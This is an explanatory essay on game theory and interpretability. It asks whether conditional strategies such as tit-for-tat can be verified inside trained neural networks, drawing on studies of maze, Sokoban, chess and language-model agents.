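# Reading conditional strategies, rather than goals, from the inside of a neural network

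## Conditional commitments and what it means to look for one in a network

A conditional commitment is a promise or threat with an "if" in it, such as "I will keep to our agreement as long as you do" or "I will retaliate if you break it." Treaties, price agreements and military deterrence depend on such commitments, and dealings between AI systems that bargain for their owners may come to depend on them too. A commitment influences the other party only if that party believes it. People judge each other's promises by reputation and by what each side stands to lose. With a computer program, another option is to open it and read what it will do.

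Most advanced AI systems, however, are neural networks, which are large arrays of numbers that nobody wrote by hand and that a training process adjusted until the outputs came out right. Interpretability researchers try to work out from these numbers what a network computes. When they have looked for a network's goals, they have mostly found things it moves towards, such as a location. Whether they could also find a conditional strategy such as "if you defect, I retaliate" is a separate question, and stating it properly requires a little game theory.

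### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the conditional promise

The usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players, here Anna and Ben, each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, with Anna's score first, are those listed as common values in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

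| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Anna scores more by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same holds for Ben, so both defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each.

Now suppose Anna moves first, and Ben tells her beforehand how he will respond. He has four possible plans: cooperate whatever she does, defect whatever she does, copy her move, or do the opposite of it. If he plans to cooperate regardless or do the opposite, she does best by defecting and taking 5. If he plans to defect regardless, she does best by defecting too. Only the plan to copy her gives her a reason to cooperate, because she then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

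But Ben has no reason to keep even the conditional promise, because once Anna has cooperated, he earns 3 by copying her and 5 by defecting. Anna expects him to defect, so she defects too. David Hume described the same problem between two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither trusts the other to return a day's labour, so both lose their harvest.

Ben lacks a credible commitment, meaning a promise or threat that the other party has good reason to believe its maker will carry out. One way to make a commitment credible is to destroy the alternatives to it, like the driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses a broader notion that fits machines better. On this definition, an agent can commit to the extent that it can cause others to predict its behaviour as accurately as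 it does itself, including how it would respond to them.

### Strategies for repeated play

Repetition can also make promises worth keeping. Suppose Anna and Ben play round after round, each seeing all the earlier moves. A history is the sequence of moves and observations up to the moment of choice. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action given that history; game theorists usually call it a strategy. We can write a history before round *t* as *h* = ((*a*₁, *b*₁), …, (*a*ₜ₋₁, *b*ₜ₋₁)), where the *a*'s are the player's own moves and the *b*'s are the counterpart's. A deterministic policy π assigns one action, C or D, to every possible *h*.

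Three such policies come up often. Tit-for-tat sets π(*h*) = C for the empty history and π(*h*) = *b*ₜ₋₁ for every other, so it opens with cooperation and then copies the counterpart's last move. Grim trigger sets π(*h*) = C if no *b* in the history is D and π(*h*) = D otherwise, so it never cooperates again after the counterpart's first defection. Always-cooperate sets π(*h*) = C for every history.

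| History so far | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Always-cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No moves yet | C | C | C |
| Counterpart has always cooperated | C | C | C |
| Counterpart defected in the last round | D | D | C |
| Counterpart defected earlier, cooperated in the last round | C | D | C |

Against a counterpart that never defects, only the first two rows occur, so an observer could not tell the three policies apart. Histories that arise in normal play are called on-path, and those that arise only if someone deviates are called off-path. The retaliation that sustains cooperation happens only in off-path histories, so it is never seen in normal play. Off-path histories are also far more numerous. A ten-round game has 349,525 possible histories at which a player might have to choose, and a single game passes through only ten of them.

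Ben also might not retaliate. Let δ be the probability that each round leads to another. If Anna defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating, she gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3), so the threat deters her when δ is above two thirds. Suppose she has defected once, and both otherwise play tit-for-tat. If Ben retaliates, they take turns defecting, and he collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If he forgives her, he collects 3 every round. Over each pair of rounds, he gets 5 by retaliating and 3 + 3δ by forgiving, so he gets more by forgiving when δ is above two thirds. Ben therefore does worse by carrying out the threat whenever it is strong enough to deter Anna. A tit-for-tat player may still intend to retaliate, but a counterpart has reason to want better evidence than a record of cooperation.

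### Programs that read each other

One response is to treat a conditional strategy as an algorithm that fixes what kind of player one is, rather than as an intention that its owner can drop when the time comes. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) worked this out for players who submit computer programs to play for them. The programs play the dilemma only once, but each can read the other's text before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player could score more by switching to a different program while the others keep theirs.

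Two such programs will serve as examples, here in simplified form:

```
CliqueBot(other):
    if other's text is identical to mine:  cooperate
    else:                                  defect

DupocBot(other):
    if I find a proof, at most k characters long,
       that other cooperates with me:      cooperate
    else:                                  defect
```

The first is Tennenholtz's own, though the name CliqueBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). When two copies of CliqueBot meet, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts don't match, CliqueBot defects, and that player gets at most 1. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. Tennenholtz presents the construction as giving a definite meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", which otherwise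 seems circular. He also proves more generally that a similar program, with a suitable punishment for deviating, supports any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold them to.

CliqueBot is brittle, though. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if someone in another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions defect on each other, even though each is built to cooperate with its own kind.

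DupocBot avoids this by testing what the other program does, regardless of how it was written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) introduced it in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, and its name abbreviates "defect unless proof of cooperation". If its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates while the other program defects, so it never gets the lone cooperator's payoff of 0. Its choice against a copy of itself is harder to work out, since each copy seems to need a proof about a copy that needs a proof, without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and both copies would defect.

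Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. "Both copies cooperate" is such a statement, because DupocBot's code makes both copies cooperate if they find a short proof of it. The short proof therefore exists, and each copy finds it.

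The pair is again a program equilibrium, but DupocBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify with a proof of at most *k* characters. It defects against a program too complex to analyse within that limit, even if that program would have cooperated.

### From a written "if" to a trained network

Both bots are only a few lines long, and a reader can find the "if", see what it tests, and see which action follows. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's weights among the things that can serve as a program, and finds that even partial transparency can support some cooperation. The theory can therefore apply to networks, but the condition is harder to find in a network's weights than in a few lines of code.

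A typical network turns its input into a list of numbers. It then multiplies the list by a large table of numbers, applies a simple fixed function to each result, and repeats these two steps many times. The final list contains a score for each available action. Roughly the same arithmetic runs whether the counterpart has just cooperated or just defected. The simple functions often contain thresholds, so in a sense the network has many small "ifs", but none of them is labelled "the counterpart has defected". If the network retaliates against defection, the rule is somewhere in the combined effect of the arithmetic.

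Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, in which case DupocBot would defect against it. Leskelä, writing about commitment between AI systems, says that the idea of agents checking each other's source code dates from a time when people expected AI to have compact, designed architectures, and that it fits poorly with systems produced by large-scale training. Leskelä adds that being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not directly let anyone verify what it will do in a particular bargain.

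The problem arises even in small networks. Researchers have trained simple ones to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a library of about 230 known strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the trained strategies "rather opaque" and says it is hard to calculate how one would act at a given point in a game. That slightly overstates the difficulty for anyone who has the weights of a deterministic network, since they can calculate its move by running it on the history so far. It is harder to know how the network would act across all the histories that nobody has run.

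### Contingent responses and targets

To say what one would be looking for, let *H* be the set of all histories and π the policy that the network computes. A contingent response is a pair (*K*, *r*). Here *K* is the condition, the set of histories in which some event has happened, such as the counterpart's defection, and *r* is an action. The policy implements the pair if both of these hold:

- for every history *h* in *K*, π(*h*) = *r*;
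- for every history *h* not in *K*, π(*h*) ≠ *r*.

For tit-for-tat, *K* is the set of histories that end with the counterpart defecting, and *r* is D. For grim trigger, *r* is also D, but *K* is the larger set of all histories in which the counterpart has defected at least once. For a policy that acts partly at random, one can replace "takes the action" with "takes it with probability close to one" and "does not" with "takes it with probability close to zero".

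Both clauses are necessary. A policy that always defects satisfies the first, because it defects after a defection, and one that always cooperates satisfies the second, but neither gives a counterpart any reason to behave well.

The definition is also empty if *K* is chosen to fit the policy. For any deterministic policy and any action, both clauses hold automatically when *K* is the set of histories in which the policy takes that action. The claim has content only if somebody specifies *K* independently of the policy's behaviour, as an event that the two parties could recognise and write into an agreement. Reading the other side's program can also be such an event, since a history includes observations as well as moves. For example, CliqueBot defects if the other program's text differs from its own.

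A target, unlike a contingent response, is a state or object that a policy moves towards from many starting points. This is what people usually mean when they report finding a goal inside a network. If a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charging dock from the kitchen, the hall and behind the sofa, the dock is its target. The dock is still its target if the robot gets stuck under one particular chair, because the definition requires many starting points, not all of them. The definition of a contingent response allows no exceptions, so a single unanswered defection or unprovoked retaliation violates it.

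The same machine can have both a target and a contingent response. If the vacuum cleaner heads for the dock whenever its battery runs low, and only then, the dock is its target, and heading there is a contingent response whose condition is the low battery.

### The tools for looking inside

Suppose a small network plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It takes the moves so far as input, scores cooperating and defecting, and plays whichever scores higher. In one five-round history, both players cooperate throughout. A second history is identical except that the other player defects in the fifth round. The network cooperates after the first history and defects after the second.

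The network's weights are the numbers set during training and fixed afterward, so they are the same for both histories. The activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from a particular input to its output. Some of these must differ between the two histories, because the scores differ.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Here they would run the network on thousands of histories, record the activations at some middle stage, and label each record according to whether the counterpart had just defected. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs "yes" when the sum passes a threshold. If it correctly classifies histories it did not see in training, the activations contain information about the defection, though the rest of the network may not use it.

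Activation patching, which some papers call an interchange intervention, can help answer that question. Researchers run the network on the all-cooperative history, replace some of its activations partway through with those recorded on the history that ends in defection, and let the computation finish. If the network now defects, the substituted activations carried a difference between the histories that was enough to change the action for this pair. If it still cooperates, the difference may lie elsewhere, or several parts of the network may carry it at once.

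Steering means adding a fixed vector, a list of numbers, to a network's activations to change its behaviour. A common method would be to take the average activations after a counterpart defects, subtract the average after it cooperates, and add a multiple of the difference while the network runs on other histories. If the network then retaliates against a counterpart that has not defected, the vector can cause retaliation. The size of the multiple needed matters a good deal, because a large enough one can move the activations to values that no real history would produce.

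## How targets and plans have been found inside trained policies

The clearest case of a target inside a network comes from a small maze-solving agent. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese. The network receives a picture of the maze and chooses a direction at each step. In every training maze, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so training never distinguished between two possible targets, the cheese and the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the trained network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the corner instead.

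### The cheese in the maze

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Each channel works like a coarse map of the picture, with one number for each small region. Mini and colleagues compared the channels by eye for different positions of the cheese and found 11 in which the high values moved with the cheese.

To test whether the network uses those channels to choose its steps, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the network on one maze, replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze, and checked which move then had the highest probability at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. If the channels carry the cheese's location and little else, the patch's effect should depend on where the cheese is in the other maze, not on the rest of that maze. Across 200 mazes, the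 patch changed the most probable move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 11% control suggests that the channels also carry a little information about other things. The 40% figure would be below 100% even if the channels carried the location perfectly, because the next step is often the same for different locations.

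The researchers then redirected the agent without using a second maze, by setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels to a large positive value. The agent often walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation, even with real cheese somewhere else. The edit worked less well the farther the chosen square was from the path to the top-right corner, and the agent sometimes ignored it, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The researchers scored the edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to one channel and 0.695 with edits to all 11. Moving the actual cheese to the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must carry the cheese's location too.

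Each steering vector worked in only one direction. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Someone who tested only the ineffective direction might have concluded that the vector was unrelated to the target.

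The cheese fits the definition of a target, since the agent moves towards it from many squares, and editing the number that marks its location moves the destination. But the agent doesn't pursue it in every maze. To study how the agent chooses between the cheese and the corner, Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split and fitted a simple statistical model to predict where it would go. The model used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the split to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. It was right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This is odd, because the agent cannot walk through walls, and it suggests that the choice depends partly on how close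 the cheese looks in the picture.

This already shows that the policy is conditional, in that the agent roughly goes to the cheese if it is near and otherwise to the corner. The pattern is too loose to count as a contingent response, since the model mispredicts where the agent goes in more than one maze in six. The researchers found it by recording the agent's behavior, and they did not locate the part of the network that decides between the two targets. They came nearest in a few patching examples. When they copied in the cheese channels from a maze whose cheese lay close to the top right, the agent walked to that spot, but it ignored copied cheese that lay far from the top right. The choice therefore seems to depend partly on the location encoded in these channels, but the researchers did not measure how reliably.

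### Plans in Sokoban

The maze network's input image shows the cheese. A plan is harder to find because it concerns moves not yet made. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. The game is useful for studying plans because the player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator of what its moves would do. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps a memory from one move to the next.

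For each square of the board, they first asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The answers are known only when the level is over, so the researchers ran the network on 3,000 levels, labelled every square with what later happened there, and trained probes to predict the labels from the network's activations at that square. Each probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, far too few to solve a puzzle by itself. Probes trained on the raw board instead of the activations did much worse. The activations therefore contained information about the agent's future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board.

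The researchers then drew the decoded answers as arrows on the board and watched them change as the network computed. The arrows joined into routes, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. In some levels an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. To measure whether the plans improve with time beyond these individual examples, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps in 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the decoded plan increasingly matched what the agent went on to do.

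Finally, the researchers changed the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. A trained probe contains a vector for each answer, and they used these as steering vectors. They added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates over 200 levels of each kind with those for vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

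| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, untrained probes | Route of a box | Same, untrained probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied a lot between untrained probes, so the narrow gap for boxes in layer 1 is weaker evidence than the wide one in layer 3. The layer 3 result is hard to explain unless the network acts on something close to what the probes decode. In some examples, the decoded plan also switches to the long route after the edit.

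Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan of another network of the same design without using a probe. In 59 of its 96 channels, high activations trace the path that the agent or a box will take, and most of the simpler channels represent a single direction. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the 59, which still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

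Because the channels had plain meanings, the researchers could interpret the weights that connect them. Some weights start a route next to a box or a marked square. Others extend a route by one square in the direction it is already going, and weaker ones let it turn. Obstacles put negative numbers into the route, and the extending weights carry these back along it. The last few steps of the route then disappear, and a different route can take over. To test this interpretation, the researchers multiplied the extending weights by 1.4. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but with the stronger weights it solved a 40 × 40 level.

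Here one can almost point to a rule in the weights that withdraws a route if it runs into an obstacle. The condition is a feature of the level, though, not another player's action.

### A language model crossing a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about a general-purpose system, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text description of a grid with walls and a goal square, and it reasoned in writing before choosing a move.

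To see whether the model had an internal map, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. A probe took these activations and a cell's coordinates and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor, or padding outside the grid. A small neural network used as the probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe was right 39.1% of the time on the same grids. The decoded maps were blurry and often showed the goal on several neighbouring cells, although the single best guess was on average less than two steps from the correct cell. With activations recorded after the reasoning, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

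The gap between the two probes affects what one can conclude. The neural probe gets information about the grid only from the activations, so they must contain it. But a probe that does that much computation itself may extract the map from a form that the rest of the model cannot use.

Arghal and colleagues compared the decoded map with the model's behaviour. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best available on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one, so they attribute many of the failures to an imprecise map rather than the lack of a goal. This evidence is limited, because the moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map. Also, two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid, so some of the agreement would be expected by chance.

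They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. From activations after the reasoning, its best version predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From activations before the reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly only 41.5% of the time but did better on long sequences. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain a faint trace of a plan several moves long.

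Arghal and colleagues mostly failed to change the model's choice of move by editing its activations. They patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Patching a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no useful effect. The choice of move shifted only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or at the last position before the answer. Patching every layer at the text of the grid comes close to giving the model a different grid to read, so the result is weak evidence about where the map is or how the model uses it. They leave open whether the map affects the choice of move.

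One of their behavioural tests can be read as a test of a conditional strategy, which is to fetch a key if a locked door blocks the way. In grids with a locked door, the agent fetched the key every time. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. The agent therefore acts correctly when the condition holds but does not reliably refrain when it fails. As with the maze, the researchers learned this from the agent's behaviour and did not look for the door's influence on the key inside the model.

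### Look-ahead in chess

Chess, unlike mazes, Sokoban and grids, has a second player. The best-studied chess network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and asked whether the network looks ahead on its own. The network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move in a single pass. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can patch one square at a time.

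They used puzzles with one winning line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. For each puzzle, they also made a corrupted board with one small change, such as an extra piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. This makes it more likely that the difference between the two boards involves look-ahead rather than a simple visual pattern.

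Then they ran Leela on the original board and patched in activations from the corrupted one, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the damage as the drop in the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered them by only 0.55 on average. In the example, the choice of the knight move depends heavily on information the network has stored at h4, a square that White's rook will not reach until White's next turn.

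Jenner and colleagues also found a component that connects the two moves. It is an attention head, a part of the network that copies information from one square to another. This head, in layer 12, often copies from the follow-up's square to the first move's square. Cutting just that link lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. A simple probe predicted the follow-up's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

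These figures apply only to hard puzzles that Leela gets right, which the researchers chose because look-ahead should be most visible there, and to a single line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer puzzles and alternative lines. In the longer puzzles, the squares of the player's later moves also mattered, up to the seventh move of the line (counting both sides), where the effect was small. To test for alternative lines, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where the network's choice was split between two first moves, each with its own likely reply and follow-up, and found 609.

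Patching the square of either line's follow-up often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This is what we would expect if the network compares the lines, because spoiling the end of one makes the other more attractive. The evidence is thinner than for single lines because Cruz had to split the puzzles into groups by the pattern of squares involved, and the groups with published results contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

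In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a newer Leela network. They broke its activations down into thousands of features, patterns that ideally each have one readable meaning, such as "an enemy rook covers this square". For the network's top two moves in a position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on each. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly favoured one of the moves. This suggests that the network works out its candidate moves largely in parallel.

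### What the chess network does with the opponent's moves

The opponent's moves gave a different result. Cruz's probes could read the squares of the opponent's replies from the activations with high accuracy, although the second reply was harder to read than the player's own move after it. But when an opponent's move landed on a square not shared with another move, patching that square showed no significant direct effect on the network's choice in any group of puzzles. This condition matters because in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that has just moved, so both moves share a square and patching cannot separate their effects.

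The player's own future moves thus have direct causal effects, while the opponent's are readable but seem to have none. This does not show that the network ignores the opponent. Jenner and colleagues had noticed the same asymmetry and, though unsure of the reason, suggest two possibilities. One is that the replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, so the network may have little to work out. The other is that the measurement registers only damage to the correct first move. If the patch did remove the opponent's reply from the computation, the network might rate that move as highly as before, or higher, because overlooking a defence does not make an attack look worse. Cruz adds that patching can miss information that the network uses indirectly or spreads over several components.

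Lin and colleagues show that facts about the opponent can strongly affect a chess network's choice of move. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, and Black's rook on f7 guards the neighbouring square g7 but not h7. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.75%. When they copied the feature for "an enemy rook covers this square" from g7 to h7, as if the rook guarded h7 too, the probability fell to 9.32%. This is a single position, but the edit is precise and has the effect a chess player would predict. The edited feature describes where the opponent's rook could capture on the present board, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would respond after a capture.

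### The common pattern and the missing reply

In all these studies, the researchers locate activations that vary with something chosen in advance, such as a place or a future move. They decode it from the activations, edit the activations, and check whether the behaviour changes to match. The edit matters most, and it mostly failed for the language model on the grid. Even a successful edit has limits, because Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found puzzles that Leela's middle layers solve and its final layers then get wrong.

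The expected effect of editing a place or a route is easy to state. If the edit moves the marker for the cheese, the agent should walk to the new spot. A reply to another agent has no such marker to move, which is one reason the pattern does not carry over directly to contingent responses.

The chess experiments come closest to testing a conditional reply, but they never vary what the opponent does. Cruz's two lines split at the player's own first move, and within each line Cruz kept only puzzles in which the network gave one reply a probability of at least 70%. Testing whether the stored follow-up changes with the opponent's reply would require lines that split at the opponent's move. For example, White would play the rook to h4 if Black captures and a different move otherwise. The version of Leela used in these experiments also receives only the current board as input, because Jenner and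 colleagues had retrained it to work without earlier positions. It therefore could not distinguish a counterpart that had just broken an agreement from one that had reached the same position honestly.

Language models do have access to the earlier moves, and when they reason about a board game they may write out what the opponent could do. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the trees of moves and countermoves from this text and finds that the models do not act on the deeper parts. A model's written reply to a possible opponent move is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do.

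In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small open-weight language models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and exchange non-binding messages before each round. In two of the models, Qwen and Falcon, they found a direction in the activations that separates messages about mutual benefit from messages about putting oneself first. They removed the component along this direction at every choice and replayed the whole ten-round game. The full replay is necessary because most consequences of a changed move appear in later rounds, as both players respond to it. Without this component, the players switched more often between cooperating and defecting.

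But a player that switches actions may be copying its counterpart, as in tit-for-tat, or alternating regardless of what its counterpart does. Lorè and colleagues saw many players of the second kind. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen players across the four games changed their action after every round. In the two games for which they give a breakdown, most pairs that alternated throughout did so in step, both choosing one action and then both choosing the other. Two tit-for-tat players never do that, because once they make the same choice, each keeps copying it.

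## Why a contingent response is harder to establish than a target

Lorè and colleagues' players defected often, so their recorded moves ruled out tit-for-tat for many pairs. A record of unbroken cooperation rules out much less, since it fits always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger equally well.

A target is easier to observe in a network's behavior than a contingent response is. Mini and colleagues could watch their maze agent walk to the cheese in maze after maze, and then ask which activations were responsible. But a disposition to retaliate can be fully present in a network without ever affecting what the network does. Careful testing removes some of the difficulties this causes.

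### How many replies a strategy contains

A deterministic player's own moves follow from its policy, so a tester only has to vary the counterpart's moves. This cuts the 349,525 histories of a ten-round game to the 1,023 that can arise. In the first four rounds, the player may have to choose after any of 15 counterpart histories: the empty one, two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three. With two possible replies to each, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 policies for these rounds. Watching the player cooperate for four rounds with a steady cooperator fixes four of the 15 replies and leaves 11 open, so 2,048 of these policies fit the record.

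Each further round doubles the number of possible histories of the counterpart's moves, so there are 1,024 of length ten. Suppose a network always cooperates unless the counterpart opens with twenty cooperations and then defects, in which case it retaliates. Only one of the 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible sequences of 21 moves triggers the retaliation. A tester who chose the counterpart's moves at random would need about 1.45 million games for an even chance of seeing it.

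That figure makes this example look harder than it is. A long run of cooperation followed by a betrayal is one of the first things a person would try, and also what a treacherous counterpart might do. Guessing works well for conditions that people find natural, so the figure matters more for conditions that training happened to produce and that nobody would think of.

Even a short memory allows a huge number of strategies. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes an early computer simulation in which players looked back no further than three rounds. Each strategy needed a reply to each of 70 possible histories, which gives 2⁷⁰ strategies, or about 10²¹.

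The same ambiguity also appears in studies of human players. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move scored 5 or 3 and switches otherwise. It differs from tit-for-tat only after rounds in which the player defected. *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (2022) reports a group of people who settled into mutual cooperation and whose play could fit either strategy.

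Language models can also behave alike until a counterpart defects. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between classic strategies and language models that are now fairly old. In one tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated 99.2% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. After a round in which only the counterpart had defected, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 15.5% of the time and Gemini 3.4%.

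In another tournament with the same 10% chance, where most players were language models, GPT-4o-mini cooperated after 47.3% of such defections. The prompts contained the same rules and differed only in the moves played so far. Unless the gap is due to chance, the model's reply depended on more than the last round, so neither percentage describes its full strategy.

### What testing from outside can settle

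Edward Moore worked out the general limits of this kind of testing in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He imagined a machine in a sealed box with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and each state produces an output. Many strategies for the repeated game are machines of this kind. Tit-for-tat, for example, has one state in which it cooperates and one in which it defects, and the counterpart's last move determines which state it is in.

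Moore proved that, whatever finite experiment a tester runs, some different machine would have given the same outputs. The tester can do better with an upper limit on the number of states. If two machines have at most *n* states each and behave differently, some sequence of fewer than 2*n* inputs will reveal the difference. For example, tit-for-tat and grim trigger have two states each. If the counterpart defects once and then cooperates, tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating while grim trigger keeps defecting.

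The number of sequences to try still grows exponentially with *n*. Moore's example works like a combination lock, in which one series of inputs leads to the unusual output. The network that waits for twenty cooperations and a defection needs only 23 states: 21 to count from zero to twenty cooperations, one to retaliate, and one to record that the sequence was missed.

A tester rarely has a useful limit on the number of states a trained network can have. A network that carries just 32 numbers of 16 bits each from one move to the next could in principle have 2⁵¹² states. Researchers can recover the far smaller state machine that some small networks use, but only by looking inside them.

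### Asking for the whole plan

Economists have the same problem when they study people, who also leave most of their possible replies unused. One solution is the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Participants state in advance what they would do in each possible situation, and the experimenter then carries out their plans.

Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, describe a game in which the first player could either take 550 points for each player or let the second player choose between two other divisions. Only five of 66 first players let the second player choose, so the strategy method produced 66 observations of how second players choose, compared with the five that ordinary play would have produced.

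People do not always act as they said they would. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of planned and actual choices. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine gave mixed results. The comparisons with no difference include simple and repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is encouraging for the method of asking people for their plans. Plans are less reliable about punishment. In one experiment where punishing a selfish move was cheap, nobody planned to do it, but 42% of those who faced a selfish move did.

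People also make threats they don't carry out. In another of the experiments, the researchers recommended grim trigger to participants. In 8 of 30 choices, participants then departed from the plan they had submitted, typically by cooperating when the plan called for defection. A stated plan can therefore make a threat look weaker or stronger than it is.

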